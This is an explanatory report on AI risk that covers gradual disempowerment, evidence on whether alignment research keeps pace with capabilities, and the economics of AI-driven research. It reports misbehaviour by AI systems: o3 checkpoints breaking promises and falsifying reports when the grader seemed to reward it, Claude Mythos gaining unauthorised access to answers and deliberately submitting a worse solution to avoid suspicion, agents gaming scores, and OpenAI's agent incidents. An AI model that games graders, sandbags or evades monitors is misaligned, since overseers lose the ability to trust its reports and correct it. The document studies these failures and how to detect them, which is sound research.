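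*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, uses a method that makes the effect on voting easier to see. It examines decisive coalitions, the groups able to settle a decision if their members agree, in terms of how many there are, how small they can be and who belongs to them. On a five-member board that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote, so there are ten possible coalitions of the smallest size.

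| Board | All people | People and AIs | All AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AIs | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AIs | 0 | 9 | 1 |

If two of a board's five members are AIs, people still have a majority, but they can decide something without an AI only if all three agree. If three members are AIs, people can't decide anything without one. People can also lose influence while holding every seat, if an AI chooses which options reach the board. In Moon and Boudreaux's end state, a single smallest coalition decides everything. But their method doesn't show whose interests an AI member serves, and an AI that faithfully voted as an absent citizen wished might increase human influence.

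People might also resist long before they lost these powers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The November 2026 votes against data centres support this objection, but they don't show that resistance would still work once a government no longer needed the people resisting.

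### Would good advisers be enough?

Davidson's strongest objection is that, if researchers had solved alignment, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful, superintelligent assistants whether they were about to lose control. They would have every reason to listen, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson can still imagine everyone losing power, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

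A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* offers a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom" as a reason for doubt. An AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't necessarily make them wiser. If someone doesn't want to question a cherished belief, an obedient assistant may not challenge it. Developers could build assistants that push people towards wiser choices, but those assistants would then be steering their users.

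*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such effects got a higher share of approving ratings than usual, which suggests that users may prefer them. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

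Sharma and colleagues' findings are a warning about training AI on what users like in the moment, but they are only weak evidence about society as a whole, because the study mostly measured the potential for harm in individual conversations. The problem seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of users giving feedback may have changed.

Even a good adviser can leave someone less able to manage alone. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures a person's loss as

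loss = (what the person could have achieved with no adviser) − (what the person can expect to achieve with one)

Both terms use the person's original goals, so a helpful adviser can make the loss negative. In the model, as the adviser's influence grows, the person becomes less able to manage without its messages, even if their goals never change.

Competition is a harder problem, because a warning helps only those who can act on it without losing to their competitors. Suppose two rival companies both receive honest advice that their directors are losing control. One makes its AI wait days for the directors' approval, while the other lets its AI decide in seconds and wins the customers. Davidson replies that governments can regulate companies, that few states lead in AI, and that rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation. The outcome then depends on whether governments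 can make and enforce agreements, as well as on the quality of the advice.

### Alignment in a wider sense

The meaning of "alignment" partly determines whether all this is a separate condition for safety. If alignment means that AI does what its developers and users intend, a perfectly aligned system can help a company addict its customers or a ministry ignore its citizens. A participant in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that "corrigibility" would solve the problem. The term usually means that an AI accepts correction and helps people correct it. A broad enough version could include preserving people's ability to correct their institutions, but developers would have to want to build it and customers would have to choose it.

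Davidson thinks the danger is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. He doubts this state would last, because millions of AIs working on alignment would either improve it steadily or prove too misaligned to help. Still, he sketches a scenario he found more convincing than he expected. About 20 leading AI companies compete, people increasingly buy assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and ideologies emerge to justify handing resources to AI. People who object use AI less, so they fall behind those who use it more.

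Better alignment research would help make the assistants more honest, but it wouldn't determine who owns the companies, what voters can veto or whether rival states keep an agreement. Institutional change is therefore a separate condition in practice, because legislators, courts and shareholders would have to bring it about.

### Using the time

Davidson would leave most of this work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and they will have better AI to help them respond. The proposal for a tax on AI use is based on the opposite view, that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to. Waiting is sensible only if people will still have enough influence to act when the problem becomes obvious.

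That would be easier to judge with good measurements, but Moon and Boudreaux say that no widely accepted ones exist. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture, based on who produces it, who selects what others see, how much social time people spend with each other rather than with AI, and how varied AI's output is. A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, collects indicators for the economy and society as well. These figures can show that AI is doing more, but not whether people could take the work back. Moon and Boudreaux therefore also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping the expertise to do so. They recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in the most important decisions.

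Kulveit and colleagues also propose limits on AI's influence, but a country that adopted them on its own could fall behind its rivals. If their objection holds, a slower takeoff helps only when people use the extra time to change their institutions. Stretching a takeoff from three years to ten would give legislatures seven more years to spread ownership of AI companies and negotiate common limits with other countries.

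## Is alignment research keeping up?

Alignment research could keep up with capabilities in two ways. Models could become more capable without misbehaving more often or more seriously, or developers could get better at detecting misbehaviour as quickly as models get better at hiding it. The first would be more reassuring, but nobody can observe it directly. Developers see only the misbehaviour they detect, so a falling count may mean that models have improved or that monitoring has started to miss more misbehaviour.

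Suppose that a developer uses two models, one after the other, for the same kind of work.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour per 1,000 tasks | 10 | 20 |
| Share that monitors detect | 80% | 20% |
| Detected cases per 1,000 tasks | 8 | 4 |

Suppose real cases of misbehaviour double from 10 to 20 while detected cases fall from 8 to 4. If the developer knew that its monitors caught only 20% of cases, it could divide 4 by 0.2 and recover the true figure of 20. But undetected cases leave no record, so the detection rate is much harder to measure than the number of detections. Tests before release have the same weakness, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends.

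Researchers can partly work around this by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether auditors find it, or by changing something that should not affect a well-aligned model and checking whether its behaviour changes. An experiment of the second kind has produced some of the most informative evidence about how alignment changes during training.

### Promises and graders

Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by rewriting the tests a program has to pass. Reward-seeking is a broader tendency to work out what the grader rewards and do that, even if the developer or user wants something else. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned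 one behave identically, so developers can't use ordinary test scores to distinguish them.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed the grader wanted. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deceptive behaviour. They used four versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The versions were saved at successive points in one training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

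The team made copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of AI-written documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader favours code with single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. The team swapped these preferences in the second copy's documents. Both styles work equally well, so if each copy uses the style its documents say the grader favours, the model is giving the grader's preference more weight than the leadership's.

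An earlier design described only one party's preference, and it failed because the researchers couldn't tell whose preference the model was following. A model that had read that EU law favoured a certain style concluded that OpenAI's leadership must want it too. Giving two parties conflicting preferences removed the ambiguity. The researchers described the conflict in documents rather than in the prompt, where models often recognise it as a test. One model chose the users' preference, reasoning that graders would reward that choice.

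The team first tried the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The method correctly identified whom the first and third were trained to please. It did less well with the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the training had not fully worked.

For o3, the team compared three coding-style choices across all six pairings of grader, users, leadership and EU law, which took 36 copies of each version. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did. Results for pairings without the grader changed much less, so better learning from documents is unlikely to explain the increase alone. On two of the four main sets, however, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

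Quotation marks are harmless, so the team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking the promise. The following table shows how often it broke the promise. Each percentage is based on about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of odds |
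|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The odds of an event with probability r are r/(1 − r). The late version's odds of breaking the promise were therefore 0.87/0.13, or 6.7, in one case and 0.09/0.91, or 0.099, in the other, a ratio of 68. For coding style, Højmark and colleagues report the logarithm of this odds ratio, because a percentage already close to 0 or 100 can't move much further.

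When the grader rewarded honesty, the figure fell from 24% in the early version to 9% in the late one. A developer whose test made it obvious that honesty counted would therefore have concluded that training had made the model more honest. The test would have hidden that the late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what the grader seemed to want. The team found the same pattern in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

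The effect of the grader's supposed wishes increased during training. The experiment doesn't show that the public o3 broke its promises as often as the tested versions did, since OpenAI gave the public model safety training and the tested versions had none. It also doesn't show that o3 became more dishonest overall. Both sets of documents made honesty a prominent subject and reduced promise-breaking in the early version to well below its usual rate.

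Results for other models vary widely. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 has probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3, so the result may mean that reward-seeking emerges only in longer or more varied training. The result is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers produces reward-seeking.

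### Which habits training spreads

Predicting reward-seeking before it appears would help researchers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a given amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking.

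A much simpler calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model thinks about what the grader wants in 1% of its attempts, and that doing so raises its average score from 0.5 to 0.6. Suppose also that training reinforces behaviour in proportion to its score. Each round then changes the odds of the habit as follows:

new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.5)

After 30 rounds, the odds have risen from 1:99 to 2.4:1, and the model thinks about the grader in 71% of its attempts. A trick that pays equally well but works on only one kind of task would also reach 71% if all 30 rounds used that task. If the rounds were split equally among ten kinds of task, the trick would be reinforced in only three rounds and would appear in 1.7% of attempts at that task, while thinking about the grader would still be reinforced in all 30.

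This is awkward for developers, because they vary training to make models more generally useful. But good habits, such as checking one's work, also spread because they help in many settings. Reward-seeking has an advantage only to the extent that it scores better than honest effort, and developers can reduce that advantage by making graders harder to fool.

Adding more examples of honest behaviour to training is not a reliable way to make a model honest. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will give the right answer to each new example, so training has nothing to correct. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, training against deceptive behaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

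### Signs of improvement

There is also evidence that alignment methods work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called most current models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what an average person would want, he thought it would be a close call, but he would probably choose Claude. He remained very worried about future models. His judgement of late-2025 models is informed but personal, and it predates most of the agents and incidents of 2026.

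Training that directly targets good behaviour has produced measured improvements. In 2026 OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage traits such as truthfulness, willingness to accept correction and openness about a model's own reasoning, and scores rose on several alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, with about 51,000 practice attempts. The model improved in subjects the training had not covered and became harder to talk into playing a harmful character. Two other open models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their AI-written scenarios were not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

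A model could score higher on alignment tests because it is better aligned or because it is better at seeking reward. The resistance to harmful characters is more convincing evidence of alignment, because the prompts push the model to behave badly. Running the o3 experiment on a model before and after this kind of training would show whether its good behaviour still depended on what the grader seemed to reward.

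Other work tries to make training less dependent on perfect detection. Developers often use automated monitors to spot cheating during training and subtract points for it. But the model loses points only for cheating that the monitor catches, so training may reward the cheating it misses, and a monitor that works well at the start can be nearly useless by the end.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) proposed a different use for the monitor. The method adds extra parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. When the monitor flags an attempt to cheat, training can change only the added parameters. Deleting them after training removes much of the cheating, including kinds the monitor never caught, and the model keeps most of what it learned about the actual task.

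The experiments used simple monitors and small models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026), the technical paper on the method, reports model sizes from 135 million to 8 billion parameters. In a further test, a 32-billion-parameter model learned from a leading model's recorded work without learning to cheat, even though that work included cheating. These results are encouraging, but the leading companies' models are larger, train for much longer and can cheat in more complicated ways. Nobody knows yet whether the added parameters would still capture most of the bad behaviour in those larger models.

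Developers have also become better at looking inside models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found distinct internal patterns for tasks that were easier or harder to cheat on. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its scores, which is good evidence that the representation affected what the model did.

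Such methods will matter more if written reasoning becomes less informative. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, then, the model acted to satisfy the grader without writing about it. In one case involving Claude Mythos, the written reasoning did reveal the problem. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Internal monitors can catch some cases that the written reasoning doesn't explain, but the number they catch doesn't show how many they miss.

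### Incidents, compute and oversight

When a model misbehaves in real use, it is harder to object that it was only reacting to a test. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, October 2026). The attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei happened in July, during an OpenAI evaluation (Brinsa, *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, 2026).

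The 19 incidents show that agents sometimes do harmful things their developer didn't intend. The count is a poor guide to whether alignment is getting better or worse, because it also depends on how much work the agents do, how closely OpenAI monitors them and which cases it publishes. If agents did ten times as much work and misbehaved half as often, there would be five times as many incidents. Closer monitoring would also raise the count, even if the agents behaved no differently.

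The severity of misbehavior matters as well as its frequency. An agent that rarely misbehaves but can break into other companies' systems may be much more dangerous than one that often deletes the wrong file. A useful record would give the number of tasks, the share that somebody monitored, the harm done in each case, and what the agent could have done if nobody had stopped it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July and that AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR reports that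 Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026).

The safety share is close to the 5% that Gan's model takes as normal. One week at one company is a small sample, though, and a small share may be enough, because some alignment work, such as designing a test or reading transcripts, needs more thought than computing power. If a company's research compute grows fourfold in a year and safety keeps its 6%, safety compute also grows fourfold, but so does the compute for making models more capable. If returns diminish, as Gan assumes, the fourfold increase would produce much less than a fourfold gain in knowledge.

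Anthropic expects the figures to change if companies agree to pace development. Whether they change would be a useful test of such an agreement, because a company that slowed capability research to let safety catch up would probably move some of the idle compute into safety. If safety's share stayed at 6% during a slowdown, most of the benefit would have to come from the extra time.

The oversight measure concerns Anthropic's ability to observe what agents do on its systems and intervene. It is closer to the second meaning of keeping up, but Anthropic could observe an action without recognising that something is wrong with it. If monitors covered 99% of agents' actions but recognised only half of the hidden misbehaviour in them, they would still miss about half of all hidden misbehaviour. A company can increase coverage by recording more, but it needs better alignment research to recognise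 more of the misbehaviour it records.

Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access that its own risk assessors have. This should make its figures more credible, though outsiders can't always publish the reasons for their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report, saying it could help other developers speed up. A company would find it harder to use that reason to withhold evidence about how often its monitors fail.

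### Can AI do the alignment research?

If AI is speeding up the work of making models more capable, it might also speed up the work of making them safe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company handing a growing share of AI development to its own systems. Those systems can write code, run experiments and read transcripts for an alignment team as well as a capabilities team. Companies hope that millions of hours of such work will make up for the shortage of human researchers.

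AI already does much of the routine work in alignment research. An AI model wrote the documents for the o3 experiment, about 4,600 for each description of what one party wanted, and AI judges scored many of the results in other studies. In July 2025 Anthropic described agents that investigate other models on their own. In one exercise, the agents had to discover a hidden goal that researchers had trained a model to pursue. A single agent succeeded in a little over 10% of its attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to about 40%.

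In April 2026 Anthropic reported a result closer to independent research. It asked a team of Claude agents to find ways for a strong model to learn well from a weaker model's imperfect answers. People will face a similar problem when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weaker model's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct answers. For example, if the weaker model scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has closed three quarters of the gap.

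Human researchers closed about a quarter of the gap in a week, and the agents closed nearly all of it within days. But some agents found ways to game the scoring, which the researchers had to notice and rule out, and the best method gave no clear improvement when Anthropic tried it on a much larger model. The experiment shows that AI can make rapid progress on an alignment problem once people have defined a numerical score for it, though a high score may not carry over to other settings.

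Many capability gains are easy to confirm. If an AI researcher claims to have made training 10% cheaper, its colleagues can run the training and check the cost. It is harder to confirm that a method will keep a much stronger model honest, because that model may not exist yet, nobody has tried the situations it will face, and it might hide evidence of failure. Anthropic could score its agents only because it had the correct answers. Alignment researchers won't have them when they need to judge whether a system more capable than they are is deceiving them.

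Reward-seeking makes this worse. An AI that aims to satisfy its reviewers will produce research that looks right to them, and on most questions the research will probably be right. It would be least reliable where reviewers can't tell good work from bad, which is also where an alignment team most needs help. This can happen without the AI plotting anything, as long as it has learned that convincing results score well.

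Researchers have partial remedies. They can ask AI for work that is hard to produce but easy to check, such as a concrete example of a model lying or a test that another laboratory can repeat. They can mix in problems whose answers they already know and see how often the AI gets them wrong. Different models can review each other's work, though models with similar training may make the same mistakes. These checks take time, and the slowest will limit the gain from using AI, just as clinical trials limit the gain from faster drug discovery.

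### How many years

Much of the disagreement about how long alignment will take is about how much of the work AI can speed up while people can still check it. Suppose the remaining research would take people ten years without help, and AI can do some of it ten times faster. The research would then take 2.8 years if AI can speed up 80% of the work, but 5.5 years if it can speed up only half. Even if AI did that half 100 times faster, the total would still be about five years.

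Amodei is closer to the optimistic end. In his November essay, he treats the size of the risk as dependent on developers' choices, including how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects AI systems to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. He believes that companies can build AI safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

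The AI Futures Project expects AI to help much less, and Lifland calls the companies' plans for using it in safety research "nebulous". The United States is nowhere near many years ahead of China, so the group concludes that a slowdown as long as it wants would probably require an international agreement. Amodei's essay rarely mentions such agreements. If he is right about the science, a country with a modest lead could use that lead to do much of the necessary work by itself.

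The AI Futures Project wants high confidence about superintelligent systems before anyone builds them. A developer who expects to learn from each generation and use it to help align the next can start with less confidence. That approach may take fewer years, but it depends on the developer noticing if a generation is misaligned, because that model would otherwise help align its successor.

Neither side has a measured rate of progress in alignment to cite. Amodei has not shown that one or two extra years would be enough, and the AI Futures Project has not shown that they wouldn't be. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls about which models to block are unavoidable, given the state of risk assessment science. Anyone who agrees has a good reason to prefer limits on compute, which an inspector can count, to rules that require someone to certify that a model is safe.

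### A test that would settle it

Some people inside the companies want to link capabilities to progress in oversight. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each company would accept common limits on how capable its models may become, and would cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a certain milestone.

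One of Pachocki's measures of capability is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies can measure it precisely, and it helps them forecast how strong a model will be. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which o3 became more sensitive to its grader. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do as agents and in how well they hide misbehaviour. The proposal's other half, a milestone for understanding and monitoring, is the part that would show whether alignment research was keeping up, but it is harder to define.

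Blind audits, repeated with every new generation of models, would be the most direct way to measure whether alignment research is keeping up. An independent team would train some copies of a company's strongest model to have and conceal a flaw, such as a secret goal or a habit of sabotaging certain kinds of work, and leave other copies unchanged. Auditors would then have a fixed amount of time and compute to find the flaws, without knowing which copies had them. Without the unchanged copies, auditors could get a perfect score by declaring every model flawed.

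If detection stayed at 90% while the models became much more capable, alignment research would be keeping up in the second sense. If it fell from 90% to 60% over three generations, research would be falling behind, even if the models scored well on ordinary tests. A company that knew its detection rate could also correct its count of real misbehaviour, as in the example of the monitors that caught only 20%.

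The audits would need a fair number of models. If auditors found the planted flaw in all of 60 models, the team could be 95% confident that the auditors would detect at least 95% of flaws of that kind. Auditors with a lower detection rate would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of finding all 60. With only ten models, a perfect result would support a rate of at least about 74% at the same confidence level. The team would have to repeat the audits for different kinds of flaw, since a method that finds secret goals may not detect sabotage.

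Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because the training that creates them can leave traces. A high score would therefore be weaker evidence than a low one, since auditors who couldn't find planted flaws would have little chance of finding natural ones. Tests like the one on o3 can partly address this problem, because they look for a tendency that ordinary training produced. On closed models, only the developer or outsiders with similar access can run these tests.

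Several years of such results would also help show how much time alignment research needs. If auditors with AI assistants found a rising share of flaws as models got stronger, Amodei's estimate of one or two extra years would look more reasonable. If their success fell with each generation, or rose only when models stayed the same for a while, the AI Futures Project would have much better evidence that the research needs many years.

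## Can AI research speed up without more chips?

If AI progress always needs more chips, the years it takes to build factories and power stations will keep a takeoff fairly gradual. Chip supply will matter much less if AI systems can greatly improve their successors using chips that companies already own. The outcome depends on a feedback loop in which better models help find better algorithms, which then produce better models.

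Researchers measure an algorithm's efficiency by how little training compute it needs to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019, when the model was released, and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. For matching GPT-2, better algorithms had the same effect as 700 times as many chips. Human researchers found most of these improvements. If AI takes over more of the search, improvements may come faster, and each one provides a better model for the next round of research.

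Acceleration in AI research is self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without more staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that an "intelligence explosion" might not follow even if AI could do all of AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that such an explosion would unquestionably follow.

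### What weakens the loop

Ideas get harder to find because researchers can make each discovery only once, and they have already made some of the easiest, such as removing duplicated text from training data. If the next doubling of efficiency takes three times as much research as the last, AI has to triple the pace of research to keep progress at the same speed.

Testing a research idea takes compute because it usually means training models with and without the change. Epoch AI estimated that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while final training runs used the other 10%. A million AI researchers could propose a great many ideas, but they would still have to share the same chips to test them.

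Some tasks may need people, and running more copies of an AI doesn't help with a task it can't do at all. Economic models often treat research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace one outstanding researcher. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

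### How well labour can replace compute

The danger of a shortage of experimental compute depends on how easily research labour can replace it. Better researchers might design smaller experiments or choose which ones to run more carefully. The exact definition of the elasticity of substitution, σ, is

σ = d ln(K/L) / d ln(w/r)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in research compute per researcher (K/L) divided by the percentage change in wages relative to the price of compute (w/r). If relative wages rise by 10% and companies respond by using 20% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. If they use only 5% more, σ is 0.5. Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

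A standard formula turns σ into an amount of research. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1, the formula becomes F = √(KL). The table below shows the factor by which research output grows if AI multiplies labour while compute stays the same.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
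| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

At σ = 2, a hundred times as much labour produces 30 times as much research. At σ = 0.5, it produces slightly less than twice as much, and no amount of labour can more than double output.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. They compared that change with the change in compute per employee and estimated σ at 2.58, so labour could replace compute quite easily.

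They then assumed instead that researchers can test important ideas only on models nearly as large as the best ones. The input that matters is the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute needed to train a leading model. Each experiment gets more expensive as leading models grow, even while the price of a unit of compute falls. On this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

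So the same data support opposite conclusions. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a σ below 1 allows an intelligence explosion on fixed compute only if new ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. If they did, human researchers could have started an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-scale experiments the same for every company and year, so the second estimate relies on an input that never changes. Epoch AI's later figures for OpenAI in 2024 put experimental compute at nine times the compute used in final runs. Even an error that large would not bias the results if it were the same every year, but nobody knows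 whether it was.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings "inconclusive". They suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### When the loop sustains itself

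Cunningham and colleagues took a different approach that avoids having to know σ. They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (gain in research per unit of capability) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort. Efficiency was roughly tripling every year, and so were staff and compute, which gives a return of ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

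The last number depends on how capability is measured. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In data on past models, doubling training compute added about 4.5 points. This gives a value of 6.5 in the formula if doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

The middle number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make AI research at least about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%.

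To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. The newer model scores 16 points more. Anthropic's engineers said in a 2026 survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09, or about 9% per point

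The product is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. By this estimate, the loop is well short of sustaining itself.

The survey is the weakest part of the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in its own survey of technical workers. Research also needs compute, so engineers' productivity is only part of research effort. If labour accounts for half of that effort, the product falls to about 0.3.

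The estimated return to research could be wrong in the other direction. Estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency differ widely, and the result is very sensitive to them. The table below applies the same formula to each estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, keeping growth in research effort at threefold and the gain per point at 9%.

| Growth in efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain per point needed | Product |
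|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.4 | 42% | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 0.8 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.1 | 13% | 0.7 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

On the highest estimate, the loop would already be self-sustaining. Pretraining is only the first stage of training, so estimates that cover every stage are probably more relevant. However, research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency is growing quickly mainly because effort is, the return to research is lower than the table suggests.

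The value of 6.5 is better measured, but it rests on the assumption that better algorithms help equally at every scale. The first two rows of the table suggest that they don't, since efficiency grew faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Suppose T is 100. Improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving it from 100 to 200 does nothing. If the developer then doubles its compute, capability jumps to 40,000. In that case, AI could discover better algorithms that would be no use until more chips arrived. But algorithms may work better at large scale only because companies expected to keep buying chips, and researchers with fixed compute might look for different ones.

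The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the current figure is probably higher. Anthropic engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, while the Claude models of 2025 did so in 50%. These measures suggest that each new model adds more to research than the last, though they don't convert into a gain per point.

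### Faster progress with a loop below 1

A product of 0.6 still makes a large difference. Suppose a company hires people and buys chips, and this would raise its algorithmic efficiency by 10% without help from AI. The resulting models improve research enough to add another 6%, those improvements add 3.6%, and so on. The total approaches

10% / (1 − 0.6) = 25%

With a product of 1.1, each round would be larger than the one before, and the total would have no limit.

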